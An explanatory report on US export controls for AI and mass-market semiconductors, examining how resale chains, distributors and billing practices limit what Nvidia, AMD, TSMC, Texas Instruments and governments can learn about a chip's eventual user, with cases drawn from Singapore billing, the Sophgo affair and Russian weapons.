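# Limits of Tracing Semiconductor Chips After Sale

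## Export controls on chips and the problem of resale

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia and AMD, the best-known American designers of these chips, sell them largely to other businesses. Some of those businesses build the chips into servers, which may pass through a distributor and one or two resellers before reaching a user. Every seller in the chain knows its own customer, but far fewer know who ends up using the chip.

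Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which countries and companies may obtain advanced AI chips, and its rules cover later sales abroad as well as the first shipment. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Both statements can be true, because a chip can be resold several times after its maker lawfully sells it.

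### Why the United States restricts AI chips

An AI chip performs an enormous number of calculations at once, as training a large model requires, whereas the microcontroller in a washing machine does one simple job and costs very little. AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia introduced in 1999 for computer games. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia's chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and Nvidia then shifted its investment towards AI. Only a few companies can manufacture these chips, and they have struggled to meet demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

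The same chip can be used in a hospital or a weapons laboratory. US law calls such goods "dual-use", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls their export. BIS has reported that China could use advanced chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. One example in the report is modelling nuclear explosions, where AI has to handle very large volumes of data.

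The controls also have a broader aim, which is to keep the United States ahead. For years Washington had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that this was no longer enough for advanced chips and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". McGuire (2025) quoted the remark in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, and said that the best American AI chips had five times the performance of China's best. McGuire helped to develop the controls in government and wants them tightened, so he was testifying as an advocate. Still, the gap he described explains why a Chinese company might go to some trouble to get an American chip.

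### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on the export, re-export and transfer of goods with both civilian and military uses. The EAR require a licence for certain transactions in AI chips but do not forbid the trade as such. The government can grant or refuse the licence.

Whether a transaction needs a licence depends partly on the item and partly on the people involved. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) distinguishes list-based controls, which cover particular technologies, from end-use and end-user controls, which cover particular purposes and organisations. Under list-based controls, a chip that exceeds the technical thresholds in BIS's Commerce Control List needs a licence for specified destinations, whoever the customer is. The best-known control of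 the second kind is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and other organisations to which exporters may not ship specified goods without a licence, even goods that could otherwise go to the same country freely. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has been on it since 2019.

Export controls on AI chips also depend on the buyer's corporate nationality. A supplier needs a license to sell them to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips are delivered. A seller in Europe therefore has to know who owns the customer as well as where the chips are going.

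When an exporter applies for a licence, BIS reviews the application together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. BIS must decide within 90 days or refer the case to the President, according to GAO. The review policy matters most to the applicant. Under a "presumption of denial", the agencies deny the application unless the applicant supplies enough evidence to overcome the presumption, while under "case-by-case review" they start without that presumption.

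All of this would be easy to get round if the rules stopped at the first foreign port. They do not. The EAR cover three kinds of movement:

- an export, from the United States to another country;
- a re-export, from one foreign country to another;
- an in-country transfer, in which the goods stay in one foreign country but pass to a different end user or end use.

If a firm in Singapore buys a server from California and resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, the resale is a re-export and needs its own licence, even though neither party is American and the server is already outside the United States.

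The rules also reach many chips that have never been in the United States, which matters because factories in Taiwan make so many of them. The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to an item made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it. Huawei's case shows why BIS wanted this rule. Khan recounts that the 2019 listing stopped direct shipments from the United States but left Huawei free to buy chips from factories abroad, such as those of Taiwan's TSMC. BIS closed that route in 2020 with a re-export rule specific to Huawei, covering chips from any factory that used American chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 it created similar rules for advanced computing chips and supercomputers.

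Export controls legally apply to a chip for life, even when American officials do not see it change hands. Officials can inspect a shipment as it leaves an American port, but one foreign company can sell a server to another without any American official seeing the goods or the paperwork. BIS learns of the sale if the parties apply for a licence, if someone reports it, or if investigators look for it. Whether a company that sold the chip earlier is liable for what happened next depends largely on what it knew or had reason to know.

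### The controls since 2022

These rules are recent. When Khan surveyed US policy in October 2020, the list-based controls on China did not cover GPUs. An American company could sell them to most Chinese customers, so long as the buyer was not on the Entity List.

On 7 October 2022 BIS released the first comprehensive rule. It required a licence, with a presumption of denial, for chips above set technical parameters going to China, and it separately restricted items for Chinese supercomputers. BIS argued that civilian and military purposes are hard to tell apart in China because Beijing promotes partnerships between its armed forces and private companies. According to GAO, the rule therefore required a licence for Americans whose work might support advanced chip production in China, even if they could not determine the precise end use. This is a blunt way to handle uncertainty about end use,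 but it is workable for a single country. Extending it to every country where someone might resell a chip would mean licensing most of the world's trade.

On 17 October 2023 BIS released two further rules. They changed the parameters that determine which chips are controlled and added measures against circumvention, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2023). They also extended the controls from China and Macau to other countries that BIS thought posed security or diversion risks, according to Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*.

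In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chip exports worldwide. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The next change went the other way. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is a powerful chip, though a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell series. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, carried this out by moving exports of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions are considerable:

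- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves.
- The recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
- The applicant must list any remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent company in, China or seven other places, among them Russia and Iran.

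The government argued for the change on the grounds that such sales would, in the words of BIS under secretary Jeffrey Kessler, "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubted that the conditions would hold. They wrote that once chips are in China, a company can redirect them and shell companies can hide who benefits, while American officials have few ways to check. They also complained that the US government had never decided whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its growth or merely influence the terms on which it grows. The complaint is fair, and it matters for tracing because the importance of a missing chip depends on which of these goals the controls serve.

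The January rule relaxed the policy only for exports from the United States. If a company in a third country already holds an H200 and wants to send it to China, BIS still presumes denial. A Chinese data centre could therefore contain two identical chips, one exported lawfully under a licence and the other supplied illegally by a reseller. An inspector could not tell them apart by their performance and would need the sales history of each.

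The latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The rule also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a licence to supply data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must obtain the licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this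 applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

### Diversion, and who "has" a chip

Diversion means moving a chip to a place, user or use for which its export was not authorised. The obvious case is smuggling across a border, but a chip can also be diverted within the country to which it was exported, if its holder sells it to a prohibited company there. Under the November 2026 rule, a change of use can require a new licence even if the chip does not move. At the December hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described concerns and press reports, not findings, about smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Estimates of how many chips are diverted are uncertain.

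People who ask who "has" a chip tend to confuse four roles: buyer, owner, operator and end user. Suppose a trading company, the buyer, orders fifty servers from a server maker and pays for them. It sells the servers to an investment fund, which becomes their owner but never handles them. The fund hires an operator, a data-centre company in another country, to house and run the machines. Finally, a software firm, the end user, rents the computing power over the internet and trains a model with it. The server maker's invoice lists only the trading company.

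One organisation can fill all four roles, as when a large technology company buys servers for its own data centre and its own research, and the invoice is then enough to identify who holds each role. When different organisations fill the roles, the terms used in the EAR fit only loosely. The licensing rules define a "purchaser" as the party who enters into the transaction abroad, and an "ultimate consignee" as the principal party abroad who receives the goods. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General instructions for license applications* (2011) defines the "end-user" as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" them. The software firm in the example uses the chips but never receives them, while the data-centre company receives them but uses them to run another company's model. Neither clearly meets the definition of an end-user, which helps explain why BIS wrote separate rules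 for data centres and addressed them to owners and operators.

Even when the chips physically reach their user, the seller may be unable to find out who that is. The US Census Bureau, which collects export declarations, describes an everyday version of this problem in *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023), its guidance for exporters of all kinds of goods. In its example, an American company sells to a foreign firm that it knows is a reseller. The reseller declines to name its customers because, for commercial reasons, it does not want its supplier to know who they are. The American company shows due diligence by asking for the customers' names and addresses, but the reseller may not provide them.

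Export controls on AI chips depend on who uses a chip, where and for what, but sellers mostly record who paid for it. A reseller may refuse to identify its customers either to protect its customer list or to hide a prohibited customer, and the refusal can look the same in both cases. How well can a chip maker or government determine a chip's user, location and purpose from records of who paid for it?

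## How AI chips are sold, and where the maker's knowledge of buyers ends

Nvidia knows the name of every company it invoices. How much more it can learn depends on which of four usual routes the chip takes to its user. A distributor can buy the chip and sell it through a reseller. A server maker can build the chip into a server and sell it either through a distributor and a reseller or directly to the customer. Nvidia can also sell a finished system itself.

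### Four routes to the customer

The smallest product is a single AI chip on a card, which the buyer slots into a suitable server. Nvidia sells these cards to distributors, which sell them to resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which they say rarely sell to end customers. There are far more resellers, mostly smaller firms around the world. Nvidia may know a distributor well but have no dealings with the reseller that sells to the end customer.

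Many customers want a whole server. Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE buy chips from Nvidia, build servers around them and sell some of those servers through distributors and resellers. A distributor adds another company between Nvidia and the user, so even if the server maker reported its sales honestly and completely, its report would name only the distributor.

A server maker can also sell directly to the organisation that will run the machines. Large cloud companies usually order servers to their own design, often from a Taiwanese manufacturer, and may discuss their needs with Nvidia long before the manufacturer orders any chips. Although the manufacturer buys the chips from Nvidia, everyone involved knows which cloud company the servers are for.

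Finally, Nvidia sells complete systems under its own DGX brand, although partner firms handle many of those sales. It also supplies some very large users directly, and they finish the build themselves or hire a system integrator, a firm that assembles and installs equipment. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to investors, listed cloud providers only as indirect customers, which buy through someone else. A year later, Nvidia's *Segment Information* listed cloud providers and AI model makers as both direct and indirect customers. Either the biggest users now buy more directly from Nvidia, or Nvidia now describes them more accurately.

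Nvidia does not publish its sales by route, so each route's share can only be estimated roughly, and the best guide is revenue by type of customer. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter ending 26 July 2026. "Hyperscale" customers, broadly the largest cloud and internet companies, accounted for 51%. Smaller AI cloud firms, industry and other enterprises accounted for 42%, and products used outside data centres, such as workstations and PCs, made up the remaining 7%.

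Hyperscale companies buy in such large quantities that they have little need for resellers. If none of them used resellers, direct sales to users by Nvidia and server makers made up at least half of Nvidia's revenue, and AI chips and servers sold through resellers made up at most 42%. The resellers' actual share is probably well below 42%, because large AI cloud firms also buy directly.

A finer split is mostly guesswork, but Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan gives one clue to the size of the server makers' direct sales. Many of the companies that build servers to order are based there, and customers headquartered there provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Single chips sold through distributors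 are probably a small part of the AI business, though no filing gives a number.

AMD uses the same server makers and distributors as Nvidia. In August 2025 The Citizen carried a report that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, and people in the trade described Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. The main difference is that AMD has no counterpart to Nvidia's DGX business. It sells chips to cloud companies and server makers, and others build the servers. AMD bought the server builder ZT Systems in 2025, but it kept the design engineers and sold the manufacturing operation to Sanmina.

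AMD's annual reports have long warned investors that some of its products leave authorised distribution channels and end up on the grey market, where unauthorised sellers trade genuine goods. The company has said that this creates inventory it cannot see, which makes demand hard to forecast. AMD was concerned with prices and planning, and the warning covers its ordinary processors as well as AI chips. But if AMD cannot count the unsold stock held by other firms, it will also have trouble identifying the eventual buyers.

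### What each seller records

Every sale leaves several records. The serial number identifies the chip or server, the invoice identifies who paid, and the delivery address shows where the goods first went. A declaration of the intended user describes who is expected to use the goods in the future, and its reliability depends on who signed it.

Companies differ in their practices, but the usual pattern is this:

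| Sale | What the seller usually records | What the chip maker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker to server maker or distributor | Order, invoice, delivery address, serial numbers | All of it, as the seller |
| Server maker to cloud company or other large user | Invoice, server serial number, delivery address, intended user | Often the customer's identity, from orders and specifications |
| Server maker or distributor to reseller | Invoice, delivery address, sometimes a declared user | Whatever the seller reports |
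| Reseller to next buyer | The reseller's own invoice and delivery papers | Usually nothing |

A serial number could in principle connect all these sales. Nvidia can match a chip's number to an invoice, and a server maker can match the chip to the server that contains it. But a reseller's invoice may list only the model and quantity, which isn't enough to trace a particular machine. The maker may see the number again years later if the owner asks for a warranty repair, but an owner who should not have the chip has good reason not to ask for one.

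The US government has records of its own. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file the details electronically. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can consult the filing, but the public cannot. Licence applications also give BIS information on quantities and declared users. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that these documents show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today. The general record-keeping rules in the EAR do not require inventory logs. BIS requires them, along with reports twice a year, only from data centres that join its validated end-user programme, which lets approved operators receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

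So BIS may know that a company received 1,000 chips over three years without knowing whether it still has 1,000.

### One server, five owners

Suppose a server maker in California buys eight AI chips from Nvidia and builds them into a server. It is the chips' first owner after Nvidia. A distributor, the second owner, buys the server for its stock. A reseller abroad, the third, orders the server for a local university, which the distributor records as the declared user. The server arrives, but the university has lost its funding and cancels. The reseller sells the server to an equipment trader in the same city, the fourth owner, who sells it to a small data-centre company, the fifth. Assume that none of these sales needs a licence and that nobody has lied.

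Nvidia's sales records end with the server maker. If the server maker reports its sales, Nvidia can also name the distributor. The distributor can name the reseller and the university, and the US government can use the export filing to identify the foreign party that received the shipment. None of them has a record of the trader or the data-centre company. The most specific entry in the distributor's file is also now wrong, because it lists the university as the user of a machine it never received.

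The missing information is in the sellers' invoices. The reseller has one made out to the trader, and the trader has one made out to the data-centre company. An investigator could rebuild the chain by visiting each firm in turn, provided that all of them had kept their papers and agreed to show them. But American officials have no general power to inspect a foreign reseller's files. Avellar and Grunewald judge that tracking chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

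Avellar and Grunewald accordingly propose a modest check of paperwork. An auditor, the exporter's compliance staff or BIS would take a random sample of chips and compare the licence, purchase order and invoice with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report. This would confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers, but it would not cover indirect sales. Even for direct sales, the two rate the check's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. They expect it to work on its own only against offenders of low to moderate sophistication. That seems right, because in the university example the paperwork for the first three owners would pass every test even though the server was somewhere else.

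### Can makers name their end users?

Tom's Hardware expressed a common view that a company could track its immediate customers and "maybe even secondary buyers", but that following products to end users would cost too much. This is about right for goods that pass through resellers. If anything, it overstates the maker's ability to track secondary buyers, whom it can identify only if the direct buyer reports them.

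Nvidia knows which companies end up with many of its chips. When a cloud company buys directly, the buyer on the invoice also owns and operates the chips, and is often one of their users. Measured by value, much of Nvidia's output goes to a few such companies, either directly or through manufacturers filling their orders. Two direct customers, which Nvidia does not name, accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue in the year to January 2026.

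Nvidia also estimates how much each indirect customer buys, so that it can tell investors how dependent it is on a few large users. It bases these estimates on purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. It has estimated that one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributes a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. That company rents the chips, so it need not appear on any invoice for them.

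The clearest case is a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments there, up to $105 billion. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years, and with limited exceptions the campus will house only Nvidia's computing equipment. Nvidia therefore knows the site, landlord, tenant and length of the lease before the data centres have opened.

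Nvidia has a similar interest in some smaller cloud firms. In the quarter to July 2026, it began promising to rent capacity from selected firms that buy its equipment, though they can still sell that capacity to others at a better price. If certain conditions are met, Nvidia takes a share of what those customers pay, so it will need at least some information about the payments.

These examples are evidence that a chip maker can know who uses some of its products, but they do not show that Nvidia could do the same for every chip. A revenue estimate can be off by a few thousand chips and still be good enough for investors, but a few thousand missing chips could matter a great deal to an export-control officer. Nvidia also gets its best information from large customers that want to be known because they need its supply, engineers or credit. A small reseller needs none of these once it has the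 server. Even when Nvidia knows which cloud company owns a chip, it may not know who rents it.

### What the Singapore figures mean

A customer's billing address may not show where its chips are shipped. Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025 show that customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion of revenue, or 18% of the total, while shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing while the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

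Singapore's government gave a similar account. Tan See Leng, a trade minister, said in February 2025 that products physically delivered to the country accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025).

A business hub like Singapore can be expected to have a high billing figure with or without smuggling, because a multinational may well run its purchasing from an office there and have the servers delivered to Ohio or Finland. Many people still found the 18% suspicious. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* observed that sales to Singapore, a city with few end users, had more than doubled since the controls began, while China's share of Nvidia's revenue had fallen.

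The explanation establishes that most of the goods went somewhere other than Singapore, but it does not give the destinations, so it does not rule out wrongdoing. Singapore authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million, Quartz reported. That would be less than 2% of what Nvidia billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025, far too little to stand out in a national total.

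During its 2026 fiscal year Nvidia stopped reporting revenue by billing address and began using the location of each customer's headquarters. It also recalculated the earlier years, so the same sales can be compared under both methods:

| Nvidia revenue, fiscal 2025 | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Included in "Other" |
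| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

The second column does not list Singapore separately. It includes Singapore in "Other" countries, which total $4.4 billion, so companies based elsewhere must account for at least $19 billion of the sales billed to Singapore. The figure for China is almost 50% higher in the second column than in the first. This means Nvidia billed about $8 billion more to China-based customers at addresses outside China than to foreign companies at addresses inside it. The increase is not evidence of diversion either, because the totals include gaming products and the less powerful AI chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell to Chinese customers that year.

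Headquarters are the better measure for export control, which depends partly on a buyer's corporate nationality, but they are no better for locating a chip. Nvidia cautions, as it did with the old figures, that the end customer and shipping location may be different from the reported location. The company must also have delivery addresses, since it calculated the 2%. But those addresses cover only its own shipments, and most AI chips go first to a factory that builds them into something else.

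### Huang's two accounts

In May 2025 Jensen Huang rejected press accounts of smuggling to China, saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system, a rack of Nvidia's newest chips at the time, weighed nearly two tonnes and would not fit in a backpack. He also said that buyers monitored themselves very carefully. According to Quartz, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, directly contradicted this denial.

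The point about weight is true but does not help much, because freight companies move two-tonne loads every day and the trade that reporters had already described was a freight business. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, a trader showed reporters evidence of a single shipment of more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips, valued at $103 million, from Hong Kong to mainland China. The investigation found no sign that the banned chips had come directly from Nvidia, which is consistent with the company's position that it obeys the rules but cannot control its entire distribution chain. That position also makes "no evidence" a weak reassurance, since a company that cannot see beyond its second buyer would not expect to have evidence of what later buyers did.

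Huang gave a different answer at the Senate hearing in December 2026. He conceded that smuggling was taking place and described a "complicated and vast" supply chain with "sources of leakages" along the path, Caro recounted. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public. Huang replied that his earlier statement had not been a lie and that he had believed one customer, Megaspeed of Singapore, was not diverting chips, Mollman reported.

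Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more exact. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. This covers only Nvidia's own customers and what Nvidia believed about them, so it does not rule out diversion by those who bought from these customers. Huang also wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government would have to work together. He mentioned Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia has developed to help detect smuggled chips, which suggests that the company no longer expects sales records to be enough.

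Caro is harsher, arguing that Nvidia grew rich on a business that never required it to ask where its chips went. He cites the Singapore billing as an example. Much of this is right, because Nvidia's revenue did not depend on the third or fourth sale of a chip, and for most of its history neither did anyone's security. But the estimates Nvidia prepares for investors show that it did ask, at least about its largest users. It had much less commercial reason to ask about a reseller's customers, who matter most for diversion.

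### The view from the factory

The same problem appears one step earlier, in manufacturing. Nvidia and AMD design chips but have them made by foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is Taiwan's TSMC, whose direct buyer is usually the chip designer. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC warned investors that its position in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the eventual users of its chips, and that it therefore cannot fully ensure that nobody diverts them.

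In October 2024, researchers who had taken apart a Huawei AI processor found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC was not supposed to be supplying Huawei and said it had shipped nothing to the company since 2020. It then halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order appeared to match the chip. When GZERO Media reported on the case, the US Commerce Department was already investigating whether TSMC had knowingly evaded the export controls. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List.

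This case complicates the idea that makers can at least trace their direct buyers. TSMC knew who Sophgo was and had its orders, invoices and chip design, which a foundry needs to make a chip. But TSMC did not reliably know whom the design was for. Sales records had not revealed this, and it was discovered only when someone took apart a product at the far end of the supply chain and examined the chip under a microscope.

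BIS responded in the same month with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The rule tells foundries to presume that a chip made with sufficiently advanced technology, broadly the 16-nanometre generation or newer, is a controlled AI chip, whatever the customer calls it. There are three main ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved or that meets its conditions for authorisation.
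- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed destinations, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes an equivalent check.

Foundries must also collect more information about some of the less established designers and report their sales to BIS.

Counting transistors is sensible because the manufacturer can measure the chip instead of relying on the buyer's description. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion, so nobody could pass it off as a modest chip. The rule counts the transistors in the finished package because a designer could otherwise order several small chips and have them joined later. If the rule had been in force earlier, an order like Sophgo's would have been much harder to place. But it does not help trace an H100 after sale. Nvidia and AMD are both on BIS's list of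 approved designers, so TSMC can accept their description of a chip and deliver it to them without asking who will buy it next.

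## Mass-market chips sold through distributors

Most chips are much simpler and cheaper than an H100. A modern car contains hundreds of small ones that regulate power, keep time or run simple programs. The American companies Texas Instruments and Analog Devices together make tens of thousands of types and sell to almost every industry. Russia's arms factories use these chips too. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Ukrainian investigators keep finding American chips in the missiles and drones they take apart. Their attempts to trace those chips back to a buyer are a good test of how useful sales records are for tracing cheap parts.

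### Why small chips are harder to trace

The Nvidia chips in the Hong Kong shipment described earlier were worth about $50,000 each, enough to justify keeping a record of each one. Many of the chips in a drone cost a few dollars or less, and the trade in them is far more scattered. Between January and October 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of "high-priority" goods (goods it wants for its weapons, including chips) in more than 800,000 transactions, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The average transaction was therefore worth at most $11,000, about a fifth of the price of one of those Nvidia chips.

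Small chips also rarely have individual serial numbers. The maker usually prints a part number and a short code for the batch or date of manufacture, and every chip in the batch has the same code. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) gives an example from a Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian drone that Ukraine shot down in August 2026. A small power diode in the drone had the code 2607, which means that the factory made it in the seventh week of 2026.

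Such a code shows when the part was made but not who bought it. If a factory makes 60,000 identical chips in a week and sells them to three distributors, which sell them to 400 customers, an investigator with one chip from a missile has 400 possible buyers. A unique serial number on each chip would narrow the 400 to one if the distributor had recorded it at the sale. Ukraine now records the serial numbers of parts it recovers from jet-powered drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026). Those numbers help only if sellers recorded them too.

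A chip may be resold several times between the distributor and the weapon. Factories that have ordered too many chips sell the surplus to brokers, who resell it to buyers who are short of them. This trade is normal and useful, but it gives prohibited buyers many possible sellers. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's presidential commissioner for sanctions policy, said that Western parts usually reach Russia through "a chain of three or four intermediaries" (YAC News, *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone*, 2026). Livingstone (2026) reported in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* that Russian missile makers can replace these intermediaries almost as fast as governments sanction them.

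A chipmaker may not know who will use its chips even when it sells them directly to the buyer. Texas Instruments sells chips on its own website, and in 2024 it apparently did not ask online customers to name an end user. In at least one case, BIS told the company about direct purchases by someone who seemed to be helping Russia and asked who the chips were for. The company did not know, and could provide only a record that the customer had ticked a box confirming that the chips were not for a military user or purpose. Texas Instruments told the subcommittee that its website also explains the export rules and requires customers to accept them.

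A chip can also become hard to trace once it is built into another product. Shumlianskyi (2026) reports in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* that the flight computers in two of Russia's newest drones come from China, where manufacturers build them specifically for the Russian drone factory and use some Western components. A distributor that sold those components to a Chinese electronics firm could have an accurate record naming the firm as the declared user, since the firm did solder the chips to a circuit board. That record would not show that the board then went to Russia.

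### The Senate inquiry

In September 2023 the Senate subcommittee, then chaired by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began examining how American chip makers were trying to keep their products out of Russian weapons. It chose AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose chips investigators had found most often in those weapons. Over the following year its staff read thousands of pages from the companies and BIS, and collected the companies' export figures for Russia and ten other countries where firms were suspected of helping Russia get chips.

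The subcommittee heard from three research groups in February 2024: the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank; the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics; and Conflict Armament Research (CAR), which documents weapons in war zones and traces their parts. The majority staff published their findings on 10 September 2024, the same day representatives of the four companies testified. One party's staff wrote the report, and they called the industry's efforts "abjectly lacking", but much of their evidence comes from the companies' own letters and records.

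The export figures are the least conclusive evidence. The four companies together shipped over 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021, nearly 12 times as many to Armenia and 2.4 times as many to Turkey. The staff saw few explanations other than the war. But a 550-fold rise implies a very low base, and the companies shipped far more chips to China and Hong Kong, where the totals fell each year. Researchers believe that most of the chips still reaching Russia pass through these two places. As with Nvidia's sales to Singapore, the totals are too large for diverted goods to stand out.

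CAR's trace requests were a more direct test. When CAR finds an American chip in a weapon, it sends the maker the details and asks for whatever the maker knows about the batch, the distributor and the end user. The staff found large differences in how the companies had responded by the summer of 2024:

| Company | Trace requests since the invasion | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | At least 23 | Answered in three to four months, with the manufacture date and, where available, the shipping date, distributor and intended user |
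| Intel | At least 31 | Answered 31, after between 1 and 14 months; more than two-thirds took six months or longer |
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 | Apparently sent CAR no findings by 18 July 2024, though it had begun to search its records |
| Analog Devices | 20 | Had not engaged by March 2024; contacted CAR in July and asked it to resend the requests |

AMD's answers are evidence that a maker can trace some of these chips at least as far as a distributor and a declared user. The declared user may be false, like the university in the earlier example, but the name gives an investigator somewhere to start. AMD may have had an easier task than Texas Instruments because its products include the programmable chips of its subsidiary Xilinx, which generally cost more and sell in smaller numbers than a simple power regulator.

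Intel's answers were of uncertain use. When CAR asked about distributors in one case, Intel referred it to the list of all authorised distributors on its public website. Analog Devices said it had approached CAR after learning that the group was a trusted partner of the US government. Texas Instruments received its first requests in August 2022 but gave no substantive answer to any request until February 2024, after the subcommittee had announced a hearing with a CAR witness. As a result, it is impossible to know how many of Texas Instruments' chips were untraceable and how many the company had not tried to trace.

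The inquiry's most useful result came from a simpler exercise, in which BIS gave each company customs data in early 2024 and asked it to compare the names with its records, including any it had of its distributors' customers. All four companies found firms that might be diverting chips to Russia and took steps to end sales to them. AMD then searched again with commercial risk-analysis software, found 11 more such firms and reported them to BIS in June.

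The companies did this by comparing lists of names, without tracing any chips. They could have done it earlier, because the KSE Institute had published a report based on similar data in June 2023. Several financial institutions contacted the institute after the report came out to ask how to get the data and what warning signs to look for, but no chip maker did.

### Audits of distributors

A maker that relies on distributors needs a way to check what they report. It can audit a distributor's sales data, customer checks and supporting documents, but none of the four companies audited every distributor's export controls every year.

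Neither Texas Instruments nor Intel routinely audited its distributors specifically for export compliance. Texas Instruments inspected its distributors' stock annually. Its contracts also allowed it to check export compliance, but it did so only if a particular concern arose, and not always then. In July 2023 an informant sent the company the names of chip families that were being diverted, the names of their intended recipients and photographs of boxes said to be bound for Russia. The chips had gone through a customer of its largest distributor. Texas Instruments investigated and blocked the customer, as did the distributor, but it did not audit the distributor. Intel regularly audited its distributors on prices and contract terms. It said that this work included export compliance, but that not every audit covered it.

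AMD and Analog Devices covered export controls in every distributor audit, but they did not audit every distributor each year. An AMD audit official told the staff that such audits were "not difficult" and were "scripted", which suggests that AMD could have done more. AMD also planned a special audit in 2024 to check whether its distributors were selling to the customers they had named. Most chipmakers have only the distributor's word for who those customers are.

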